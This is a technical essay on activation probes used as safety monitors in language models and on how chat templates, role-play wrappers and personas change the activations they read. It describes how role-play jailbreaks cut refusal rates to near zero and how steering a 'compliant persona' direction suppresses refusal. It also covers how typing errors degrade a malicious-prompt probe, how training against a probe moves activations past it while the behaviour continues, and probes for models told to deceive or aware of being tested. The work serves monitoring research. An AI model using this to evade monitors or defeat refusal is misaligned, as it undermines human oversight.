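# Safety-relevant features that survive changes of chat template in language models

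## Chat templates, activation probes and what invariance means

An activation monitor is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a prompt. It raises an alarm when they resemble the numbers associated with harmful requests, deception or whatever else the operator wants to catch. Such monitors need only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Developers now also design these monitors, or probes, for production systems, including Google's Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that they perform poorly on long contexts and conversations with many turns.

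A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, depend on the whole prompt, including its formatting. If a developer changes the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message starts and stops, or a user presents the request as a scene in a play, the activations change even though the request is the same. A monitor that worked in one format may then miss the same requests in another. Researchers would like to read features that are template-invariant, meaning unchanged by such a switch, but "unchanged" can mean several things, and the difference matters to anyone running a monitor.

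### One request in two chat templates

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In an example from Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, the word "tokenization" becomes two tokens, "token" and "ization". Other tokens, called control tokens or special tokens, mark structure such as the start of a turn. The model receives a conversation between any number of speakers as a single token sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* calls this the critical insight about chat models. The chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking and turn the conversation into that sequence.

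The request "How can I kill a Python process?" comes from XSTest, a test set that includes safe questions with alarming words alongside unsafe questions in similar words. The table below shows, in order, what the model receives for this request under two templates, the one for Llama 3 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* and the ChatML format that Qwen uses.

| Part of the sequence | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
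|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | a begin-of-text token | nothing |
| System message (optional) | a header with the word "system", the message, an end-of-turn token | a turn-start token, the word "system", a newline, the message, a turn-end token |
| Opening of the user's turn | a header-opening token, the word "user", a header-closing token, two newlines | a turn-start token, the word "user", a newline |
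| Request | How can I kill a Python process? | How can I kill a Python process? |
| End of the user's turn | an end-of-turn token | a turn-end token, a newline |
| Opening of the model's turn | a header-opening token, the word "assistant", a header-closing token, two newlines | a turn-start token, the word "assistant", a newline |

The system message holds the operator's standing instructions, such as a persona or a tone. The last two rows show the closing template tokens, which sit between the end of the user's text and the model's first output token. Some papers call them post-instruction tokens. Each template has five, since Llama 3's two newlines form a single token. Many probes read the model's activations at these tokens, after the model has processed the whole request.

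Chat templates change more often than one might expect. Hugging Face points out that two chat models fine-tuned from the same Mistral-7B base use different control tokens, and that either would perform drastically worse if given the wrong ones. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists new header and end-of-turn tokens for Llama 4, so a monitor carried over from Llama 3 has to work with a new template as well as a new model. The text can change even within one model, since the system message in Meta's Llama 3.1 example includes the current date.

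A wrapper, unlike a chat template, is text placed around the request inside the prompt, such as a role-play scene or a jailbreak template (a stock text meant to get a model past its refusals). It would go in the request row of the table, next to the question about Python. The operator's software adds the chat template, while the wrapper usually comes from the user, who may be trying to defeat the monitor. Papers often call both "templates". *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) lists six attack templates with slots for the attacker's goal, the user's name and the model's name, and all six are wrappers in the sense used here. One can separate the effect of the request from the effect of the text around it by using a matched pair, which is a harmful and a harmless request in the same chat template or wrapper.

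### From activations to a score

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, is a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, that starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer adds to this vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a step that processes each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of this stream at one layer and one token position, and in Llama-3.1-8B it consists of 4,096 numbers. Because attention only looks backwards, the activations on the request depend on the template tokens before it but not on those after it. The activations on the closing template tokens can carry information about the request and everything else that precedes them.

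A direction is a vector in this space along which one reads a property. The simplest way to get one is the difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts, record the activation at a chosen layer and token position each time, and take the average; do the same for harmless prompts; subtract:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

The dot product of r with a new activation is a single number, and it tends to be higher for harmful prompts.

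*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and reading the activations at the closing template tokens. Removing the resulting "refusal direction" from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

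*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since complicated this picture. It computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The same recipe is still in use, though not always with the same classes. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the mean over prompts the model answered from the mean over prompts it refused, instead of comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. A jailbroken model may comply with a plainly harmful request, so a monitor built on refusal could miss it.

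A linear probe generalises the idea. It computes a score

s = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w is a vector of weights and b is an offset. One can set w to the difference of means, or let logistic regression, a standard fitting method, learn w and b from labelled activations. Either way the score depends only on the part of x that lies along w. Tsatsos draws the consequence: an activation can move any distance perpendicular to w without altering the score. So a new template may shift the activations a long way and leave the probe's output untouched, or shift them a little in an unlucky direction and ruin it.

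A probe becomes a monitor once it has a threshold and a rule for what happens when a score passes it, such as blocking the reply or sending the conversation to a human. Two numbers then describe its performance: the detection rate (the share of harmful inputs above the threshold) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs above it). Both depend on where the threshold sits. The AUROC, or AUC in some papers, does not. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect ranking. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the two means lie d standard deviations apart, then

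AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Harmless traffic usually far outweighs harmful traffic, so operators also care about the detection rate at 1% false positives: the share of harmful inputs caught when the threshold lets one harmless input in a hundred raise an alarm.

### Score, ranking and direction

Suppose an operator takes a probe that worked under one template and applies it unchanged under another. Score invariance means that the scores stay the same, so the old threshold still works. Ranking invariance means that harmful requests still score above harmless ones within the new template, although the scores may have shifted overall, in which case the threshold must shift too. Direction invariance means only that the same vector w still separates the two classes, even if the gap has narrowed or harmless requests now score higher. For example, a probe with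 an AUROC of 0.02 has lost its ranking but kept its direction, and flipping its sign would restore the ranking. Score invariance implies ranking invariance, which implies direction invariance, but the reverse implications do not hold.

In an invented example, the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the operator set the threshold at 1.5 while working with template A.

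| | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmful requests | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Mean score, harmless requests | 0 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Harmful requests caught at threshold 1.5 | 93% | 31% | 14% |
| Harmless requests flagged at threshold 1.5 | 7% | 0.02% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Harmful requests caught at 1% false positives, threshold reset | 75% | 75% | 2% |

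Under template B, every score is 2 lower, but the gap between the classes is still 3. The ranking is unchanged, so someone who checked only the AUROC would find nothing wrong, even though the monitor now lets through more than two thirds of harmful requests. The operator would see only a drop in alarms, with false positives nearly gone, and would have no warning of the problem. Moving the threshold to −0.5 restores the original 93% and 7%.

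That repair requires the operator to know which template each request used. A harmful request under B outscores a harmless one under A only 76% of the time, and if traffic is split evenly between the two templates, the overall AUROC is 0.93. Anyone claiming ranking invariance should therefore state whether they compared requests within each template or across templates.

No threshold makes the probe usable with template C. To catch 93% of harmful requests again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to −1.1, which would also flag 90% of harmless requests.

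Real shifts are rarely as clean as B. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message and ran a probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold did not restore the old performance, because the errors pushed malicious messages below the threshold more readily than they pushed benign ones above it. The AUROC averages over all pairs of malicious and benign examples, most of them easy to tell apart, so it can stay high even when the probe gets worse on the borderline cases that matter at a strict threshold.

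A change of dataset can hurt performance more. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but they caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. The ranking was also worse, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, so the failure was partly B and partly C.

### A changed direction or missing information

A probe could fail as it does under template C for two reasons. The model may still separate harmful from harmless requests equally well but along a different direction, or the information may no longer be present at that layer and token position.

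To test whether a new template removes information from the activations or only changes the direction that encodes it, we can compare a frozen probe, carried over unchanged, with a refitted probe, trained again on labelled examples in the new template. If the frozen probe scores 0.56 on held-out requests and the refitted one scores 0.98, the information is still there but its direction has changed.

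Only a large change of direction would produce a failure like C. If the two classes form equal, round clouds and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, a frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. In the example, a rotation of 35° would cut the gap from 3 to about 2.5 and the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.96. Rotation alone would have to reach about 86° to match the result for template C. The measurements in Tsatsos fit this, although they compare models, not templates, and use raw text with no chat template. Between four base models and their fine-tuned successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC of the frozen probes on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. On the distilled successors (models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning), the frozen probes reached 0.875 to 0.942, and probes refitted on the successor reached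 0.881 to 0.958. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the old one still separates the classes.

Fine-tuning can also produce something closer to template B. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training models against a frozen probe moved their activations across the probe's boundary, but the unwanted behaviour continued. Freshly trained probes could still detect the property.

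Refitting a probe often recovers only part of the performance it lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The paper declines to attribute that half to rotation and the rest to lost information, and I think that is right.

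 A refitted probe has fresh errors of its own, and two AUROCs do not divide a loss into causes.

A frozen probe's failure is weak evidence that information has been lost. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes in random networks transferred to fresh numbered text at 20.6–28.9%, but at only 11.1–12.2% when the numbering was removed from the same text. The paper states that this does not establish that the representation holds no recoverable information. A refitted linear probe's failure is stronger evidence, but still not conclusive. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that a linear probe can decode, and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

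Refitting can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making it look as if a model has lost information it still represents. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained probes to read the bit using only conversations with allies, then tested them on conversations with rivals. Across 14 variants of the system prompt, on a Llama-3.1-8B model with fixed weights, probes refitted for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe from a reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the variant with the widest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had been perfect on held-out conversations with allies.

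The training examples explain how this can happen. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the labels don't determine which of the two a probe measures. In conversations with a rival, they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer ranks the true bit backwards. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to lie to rivals, a probe fitted only on ally conversations scored 0.006 at the final layer, while probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. Those probes had about twice as many examples, including rival conversations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, but it does show that the true bit could still be read from the activations.

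## Why the same request produces different activations under another template

Attention in chat models is causal, so each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A new template can therefore change activations only from the first changed token onward.

### What a change of template can reach

If a developer changes only the closing template tokens after the request about the Python process, the activations on the words of the request stay the same, apart from rounding error. A new system message affects more activations, because it comes first and every later token can attend to it.

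| What changes | Activations on the request | Activations on the closing template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| System message or user header | Can change | Can change |
| Wrapper text before the request | Can change | Can change |
| Wrapper text after the request | Cannot change | Can change |
| Closing template tokens | Cannot change | Change |

This assumes that the request still splits into the same tokens. Wrapper text directly after the request can change the split, for instance if the tokenizer joins the final question mark and a following line break into one token. The table also covers only the first turn of a conversation. In the second turn, the first turn's closing template tokens come before the new request, so changing them can also alter the new request's activations.

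In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out that the template tokens before the request carry no information about it, and they leave those tokens out of their analysis. A probe on those tokens would give the same score to every request.

A new system message can therefore affect both a probe that averages over the request tokens and a probe on the closing tokens, but new closing tokens can affect only the latter. Developers can test their code by changing only the closing tokens. If the activations on the request change by more than rounding error, the code is probably reading the wrong positions.

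### Template shift and interaction

A change in the activations need not harm a probe. To see when it does, it helps to write the activation as a sum. Fix a layer and a token position, and let y be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Under template t, the activation is

x = m + u_t + y·v + y·z_t + noise

Here m is the overall mean across templates and classes. The template shift u_t moves all requests under template t by the same amount. The label shift v is the separation between harmful and harmless requests that all templates share, and the interaction z_t is the part of the separation specific to template t. The noise covers other differences between requests, such as topic. The same definitions apply if a wrapper replaces the template.

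A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with its weights w. The template shift u_t moves the midpoint between the two classes' mean scores by w · u_t, so the threshold should move by the same amount. The gap between the mean scores is 2w · (v + z_t), so the interaction z_t can widen, narrow or reverse it. In the invented example, templates A and B had the same gap of 3 and differed only by a template shift. Under C the gap shrank to 0.2, which only an interaction can cause.

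In the same sum, m and u_t are common to both classes and cancel, so the difference of means within template t is 2(v + z_t). The template shift u_t therefore cannot change the direction of this difference, however large it is. Only z_t can change it from one template to another.

An interaction can turn the difference of means without reducing the gap in a frozen probe's scores. Suppose w points along v, and the interaction is perpendicular to v and equally long. The difference of means turns by 45°, but the gap in the frozen probe's scores remains 3. A refitted probe would find a gap of about 4.2 along the new direction, so the frozen probe only misses an improvement. An interaction that points against v does reduce the gap. If it is half as long as v, it halves the gap, and if it is longer than v, it reverses the ranking.

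Noise can also differ between templates. If a wrapper doubled the spread of scores in both classes and left the means unchanged, the AUROC in the example would fall from 0.98 to 0.86.

One can always choose the terms of this sum to match the class means exactly, so writing the means this way requires no assumptions about the model. A template-invariant ranking depends on the empirical claim that the interaction is small or mostly orthogonal to w.

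Work on lie detection has found interactions that are neither. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, recorded activations on true and false statements, some affirmative ("The city of Bhopal is in India") and some negated with the word "not". They modelled each activation as

x ≈ μ + τ·g + τ·p·q

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the mean of the dataset the statement came from. (They write the vectors g and q as t_G and t_P.) The vector g separates true from false in both kinds of statement, and q is the interaction. In Llama-3-8B, g reached an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. On topics held out of the fit, q ranked affirmative statements almost perfectly and negated ones almost perfectly in reverse.

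This explains why earlier truth probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Such a probe learns roughly the direction g + q, but true and false negated statements separate along g − q. The dot product of the two directions is |g|² − |q|², so if g and q have similar lengths, the probe does little better than chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) has since replicated the general direction g on Gemma 2 9B, where it separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 even though the model had been instructed to deceive.

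Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how earlier text changes a model's activations on the same question and answer. They fitted a "factuality" probe to Gemma 3 27B's activations on the answer "Yes" or "No" to simple science questions. They then put a short exchange before held-out questions, announcing that it was opposite day and giving a few inverted answers. The gap between the probe's scores for true and false answers shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones. An "ethics" probe also reversed.

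Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe with opposite-day examples in the training data because it might have been tracking whichever answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed conversations in which a model claims to be conscious or describes itself as a god. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the ranking reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. One interaction term per template is therefore too coarse, because the same preceding text can reverse the ranking for some questions and not for others. A developer who tests a new system prompt only on general requests could miss a failure that occurs only on requests related to that prompt.

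### Refusal and the closing template tokens

Leong and colleagues asked how much a model's refusal depends on the closing template tokens. They studied six safety-trained chat models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they built a separate set of pairs, matching harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with harmless instructions of the same length in tokens.

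Leong and colleagues first measured attention. Each transformer layer contains many attention heads. Each head assigns the current and earlier positions weights that sum to one, then takes a weighted average of information from those positions. At the last token of the prompt, the researchers added up each head's weights on the request and, separately, on the closing template tokens. In all six models, harmful prompts tended to shift attention from the request to the template. For example, one head in the 17th layer of Llama-3-8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless question about green tea, but on the template's word "assistant" when the request was about evading plagiarism detection.

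Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the model's decision depends on them. To test this dependence, Leong and colleagues used activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while replacing some of its internal values with those from a run on another. They replaced value states, the vectors that a head averages according to its attention weights. In each test, they ran a harmful prompt and swapped in value states from its harmless partner, either at the request tokens or at all the closing template tokens except the last, leaving the other region unchanged.

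The researchers measured the effect with what they call a compliance probe, the difference between the mean activations for harmless and harmful prompts, taken from the final layer at the last token. A higher score should mean the model is more inclined to comply. In cross-validation, the probe classified prompts with an average accuracy of 98.7%. They patched the heads cumulatively, starting with the most influential, and expressed each effect as a fraction of the score gap between the two prompts.

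Patching only a few heads in the template region moved the score substantially, while patching the request region moved it little. In most of the models, a wide gap remained between the two as the number of patched heads grew. Leong and colleagues conclude that these models base their initial decision on information gathered in the template region, and call the pattern template-anchored safety alignment.

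The experiment identifies the route by which information about harm reaches the last token, which does not settle where the model first recognises the harm. The closing template tokens are the same in every prompt, so whatever they hold about a particular request must have come from the request through attention. When Leong and colleagues patched the request region, the template region still held what it had gathered from the harmful original, and the last token could still read it there. The small effect of patching the request therefore doesn't mean that the request tokens lack the information. (Other work finds harmfulness easiest to read at the request and refusal at the closing tokens.)

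Leong and colleagues labelled the probe's training data by whether the prompt was harmful, not by whether the model complied. The 98.7% is therefore the probe's accuracy at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. It indicates compliance only when the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so it fails for jailbreaks, where the model answers a harmful prompt.

They also probed Llama-3-8B on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak, using a separate difference-of-means probe for each layer and each of the five closing tokens. When a jailbreak succeeded, the activations looked less harmful at all five tokens. When one failed, the activations at the last few tokens looked harmless in the early layers but about as harmful as those for an ordinary harmful request in the middle layers. One of the two methods adds a string of characters after the request, so it cannot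 have changed the activations on the request itself.

All six models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters, and Leong and colleagues say they don't claim the pattern is universal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of models, which also included Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn partway through a response and trained linear probes on them. These probes distinguished harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy, better than probes on the last ordinary token of the response. Harmfulness can therefore be read from these tokens in later models too, but this doesn't show that refusal depends on that information. Immediately after the prompt, harmful and harmless conversations still overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The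 data included jailbreak attempts, which may explain why the separation was much worse than for the plain requests that Leong and colleagues used.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the template tokens just before the answer mark the end of the thinking rather than the end of the prompt. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal probe's score through this process. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed high during the thinking and dropped sharply at the tokens that close it. Two better-aligned families, Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

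It is also unclear how much of the decision to refuse remains open when the thinking starts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the beginning of the thinking already strongly encodes whether the model will refuse, and that later thinking often has limited influence. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the chain of thought does affect the outcome, and traced some refusals to points within it by regenerating the text from each sentence onwards. The tracing used prompts on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, so both findings may be right, but for different prompts. Either way, one can't assume that a reasoning model makes its decision at the closing tokens of the prompt.

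### Why chat training puts features on template tokens

A base model, trained only to continue text, makes little use of chat-template tokens. Chat training then puts the same few tokens before every response. These tokens have no content of their own, and they come after the whole request and immediately before the reply's opening words, where refusals usually appear. This makes them a convenient place for the model to collect the information that determines how the reply begins. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that repeated training on immediate refusals concentrates the safety signal in these tokens. As far as I know, nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without a fixed template.

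What chat training adds to a model is easier to measure. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. It describes each activation as a combination of a few features and gives every feature one vector for the base model and another for the chat model. A feature is "chat-only" if its base vector is close to zero. An earlier method of training crosscoders mislabelled many shared features as chat-only, so the team used one that largely avoids this error. They found several chat-only features related to refusal, including one that responds to requests for harmful instructions.

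About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. To test whether those positions matter, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model. At one middle layer, they used the chat model's activations on the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else, then ran the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's, which is zero when the predictions agree. It was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 near the start.

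This worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the chat-only features to the base model at every position, which had closed 50% of the gap near the start of the response. Measured at this layer, activations at a handful of positions account for roughly half of what chat training changed near the start of the response. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models, and their method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that it made active in new places.

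If a model learned to gather safety information at particular tokens, a template without those tokens may disrupt both how the model gathers that information and how it is read. This would add an interaction to the sum as well as a shift. A model trained on several templates might be less affected, but neither study tests this.

### Role-play wrappers and personas

A role-play wrapper leaves the template tokens in place but changes the information that reaches them. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) took harmful requests from two public test sets, wrote a harmless counterpart to each on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into four role-play wrappers. The four models they tested refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without a wrapper and 0% to 10.4% with one.

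For the requests that a model refused only when they came without the wrapper, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the difference of means r between the plain harmful and harmless requests, and the difference δ between the same requests inside the wrapper. They then compared the two:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The wrapper's own shift cancels from δ, as in any matched pair, so a difference-of-means probe built on these plain requests would keep a fraction ρ of its gap inside the wrapper. In the late layers of three models, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 on the request tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 on the closing template tokens. Even for requests that the model still refused inside the wrapper, ρ was only 0.26 to 0.30 on the closing tokens, which means a frozen probe there would have lost about 70% of its gap.

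Most of these figures are confounded because the plain prompts came with a system message ("You are a helpful assistant.") and the wrapped ones did not. Gemma 2 9B is the exception, since its template accepts no system message, and its values were similar, at 0.80 on the request and 0.11 on the closing tokens. In that model, the difference of means on the closing tokens showed two signs of an interaction. It shrank to about a quarter of its length, and it turned by roughly 60° (dividing 0.11 by a quarter gives a cosine of a little under 0.5).

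The activations may differ partly because of the persona specified in the wrapper. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 characters and averaged the activations over the responses for each. These averages varied most along an axis from fantastical characters to ones resembling the default assistant, whose own activations lay close to one end. Role prompts therefore shift the activations systematically. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations within their normal range along a similar axis, persona-based jailbreaks worked less well.

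In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Zhong and Li (2026) studied how a persona might suppress refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a "compliant persona" direction from the difference of means between prompts with opposite instructions about how compliant to be, then added it to the activations at layer 20 while each model processed 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56% of its replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and it complied in 42%. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

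Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal in Llama. Adding a refusal direction at layer 14 had almost no effect (2.6% refusal), while adding it at layer 22 raised refusal to 42.8%. Removing the persona direction from the activations worked better, raising refusal to 96.8% at layer 20 and 85.9% at layer 22. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left the rate at 1.6%. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but the persona stops it from being expressed in the late layers.

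Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 deletes the vector immediately after its insertion, so we would expect a return to normal regardless of where refusal forms. The result at layer 22 is more informative, because the vector had passed through two further layers and removing it still restored most refusals. The failure at layer 14 is hard to interpret because adding refusal there seems to cause a separate problem. When Zhong and Li combined it with removing the persona direction at layer 22, Llama refused only 31.9% of requests.

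They also argue that the persona vector does not simply cancel refusal, because the two directions are close to perpendicular, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But some direct cancellation remains possible, because they added the vector at three times a reference length, which in Llama still moved activations against the refusal direction by about half the reference length.

Even so, the experiment shows why a template shift in one layer can become an interaction in a later one. Zhong and Li added the same vector to every prompt, which shifts all the activations at layer 20 equally and preserves the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Later layers are nonlinear, so the shift can change how they process that difference. A probe at layer 20 might need only a new threshold, while one at layer 28 might no longer rank prompts correctly.

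Zhong and Li did not test role-play prompts, so the evidence that a wrapper affects refusal by changing the persona comes from other work. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model to have an "evil" persona and found that successful jailbreaks matching this persona strongly activated its direction, while direct harmful requests that failed stayed near the baseline. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tried to defend models against role-play attacks. On Falcon-Mamba, which is not a transformer, the attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time when the defence suppressed the persona direction, 38.0% when it amplified refusal, and 17.5% when it did both. On Mistral-7B, a transformer, doing both only reduced success from 86.0% to 51.0%, so a correction that works in one model may not work in another. In transformers, this paper also found that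 the persona direction pointed the same way as refusal, whereas Zhong and Li found it pointing slightly against refusal. The two papers evidently use "persona" for different directions.

### Style, length and vocabulary

A wrapper would alter the activations even if the model ignored the persona, because it adds vocabulary and length. A scene about a bank robbery, for example, puts words about crime in front of harmless and harmful requests alike. Length matters because a head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight on the wrapper leaves less for the rest of the prompt. If the wrapper takes 80% of a head's attention and the other tokens keep their relative weights, the request contributes a fifth of what it did before. That shrinks the difference between a harmful and a harmless request in the head's output, so length alone can produce an interaction.

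Little evidence separates these effects from that of the persona. Lu and colleagues found that their persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses, and suggest that the remainder reflects content and syntax. Style could account for much of that remainder, though they measured responses, not wrappers. The conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed allow a more direct comparison. A role-play conversation could reverse the factuality ranking on its own topic, but a science-fiction story presented plainly as a story had a much weaker effect, so putting long and unusual text before a question was not enough to reproduce the effect of the role-play.

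## Measuring how much of a direction comes from the prompt used to extract it

The text around a request changes the activations, so part of any direction may come from the prompts used to extract it. To measure that part, researchers can extract a direction with each of several versions of the surrounding text, then compare the directions and their scores. Noël (2026) did this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* for evaluation awareness, a model's apparent recognition that someone is testing it.

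### Crossing the framings

Researchers usually extract a direction for evaluation awareness by taking the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, or deployment. Noël wrote six framings for each class. A framing is a short passage about the model's situation, placed in the system message if the model accepts one. In one evaluation framing, an oversight team is watching the session live. In one deployment framing, the model is an agent halfway through a job for a user. The procedure had four steps:

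1. Put the same task texts, identical to the byte, under all twelve framings.
2. Average the activations over the tokens of each prompt, at every layer.
3. Pair each evaluation framing with each deployment framing and subtract the means, which gives 36 directions per model.
4. Score each direction on 400 other prompts, labelled as tests or real use.

The score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across all layers. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking scores as high as a perfect one.

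Noël compared the directions in ten models from four families, none larger than 7 billion parameters. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while two directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68°.

The average cosine of 0.37 includes both directions that share one framing and directions that share neither. Noël attributes about 27% of the variance in the directions to what all the pairs have in common, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. These shares imply that two directions should have a cosine of about 0.27 if they share neither framing, 0.59 if they share the deployment framing and 0.67 if they share the evaluation framing. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these values average 0.37.

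The near-perfect agreement between halves is unsurprising because both classes contain the same task texts, which largely cancel in the subtraction. Even a single task text recovers the direction with a cosine of 0.99. When Noël repeated this check on prompts from an earlier study by Manek (2026), which vary in wording from item to item, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14.

Researchers have compared scores like these across models to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that the score rises with model size, while Manek's results suggested that it falls. Noël got both results from the same four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) by changing the framings. Across the 36 pairs of evaluation and deployment framings, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive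 for 21. With the oversight framing for evaluation, the correlation was +0.94 when the deployment framing described an agent at work and −0.82 when it described a private chat.

A correlation over four points can easily be extreme. In the +0.94 case, the scores rose only from 0.170 to 0.217. To check whether the trends were noise, Noël repeatedly split the 400 test prompts in half and recomputed the slope for each pair of framings on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, so most of the variation between pairs was reproducible. Positive and negative trends also appeared across six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, although most pairs gave a positive trend (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2).

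### Dividing the variance of the scores

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, to find out where the variation in the scores comes from. The method separates the object of measurement, which is what one wants to compare, from the facets, which are the choices one could have made differently. Here the object is the model, and the facets are the pair of framings and the test prompts, which he divided into four blocks. With a score for every combination, he could estimate how much of the variance came from each factor and from their interactions, and he found that the model accounted for 0.8%.

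The reliability of a ranking of models is then

Eρ² = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(k·n))

where k is the number of framing pairs one averages over and n is the number of blocks of test prompts. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally ask for 0.80. The numerator is the variance one wants to measure, and the other terms in the denominator are variance that can change the order of the models.

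| Term | Source of variance | Size if M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M | Differences between models that persist across framings and test prompts | 1 |
| F | Model by framing: some framing pairs favour one model, some another | 46 |
| I | Model by item: some test prompts favour one model, some another | 3.4 |
| R | Residual: the three-way interaction and everything unexplained | 32 |

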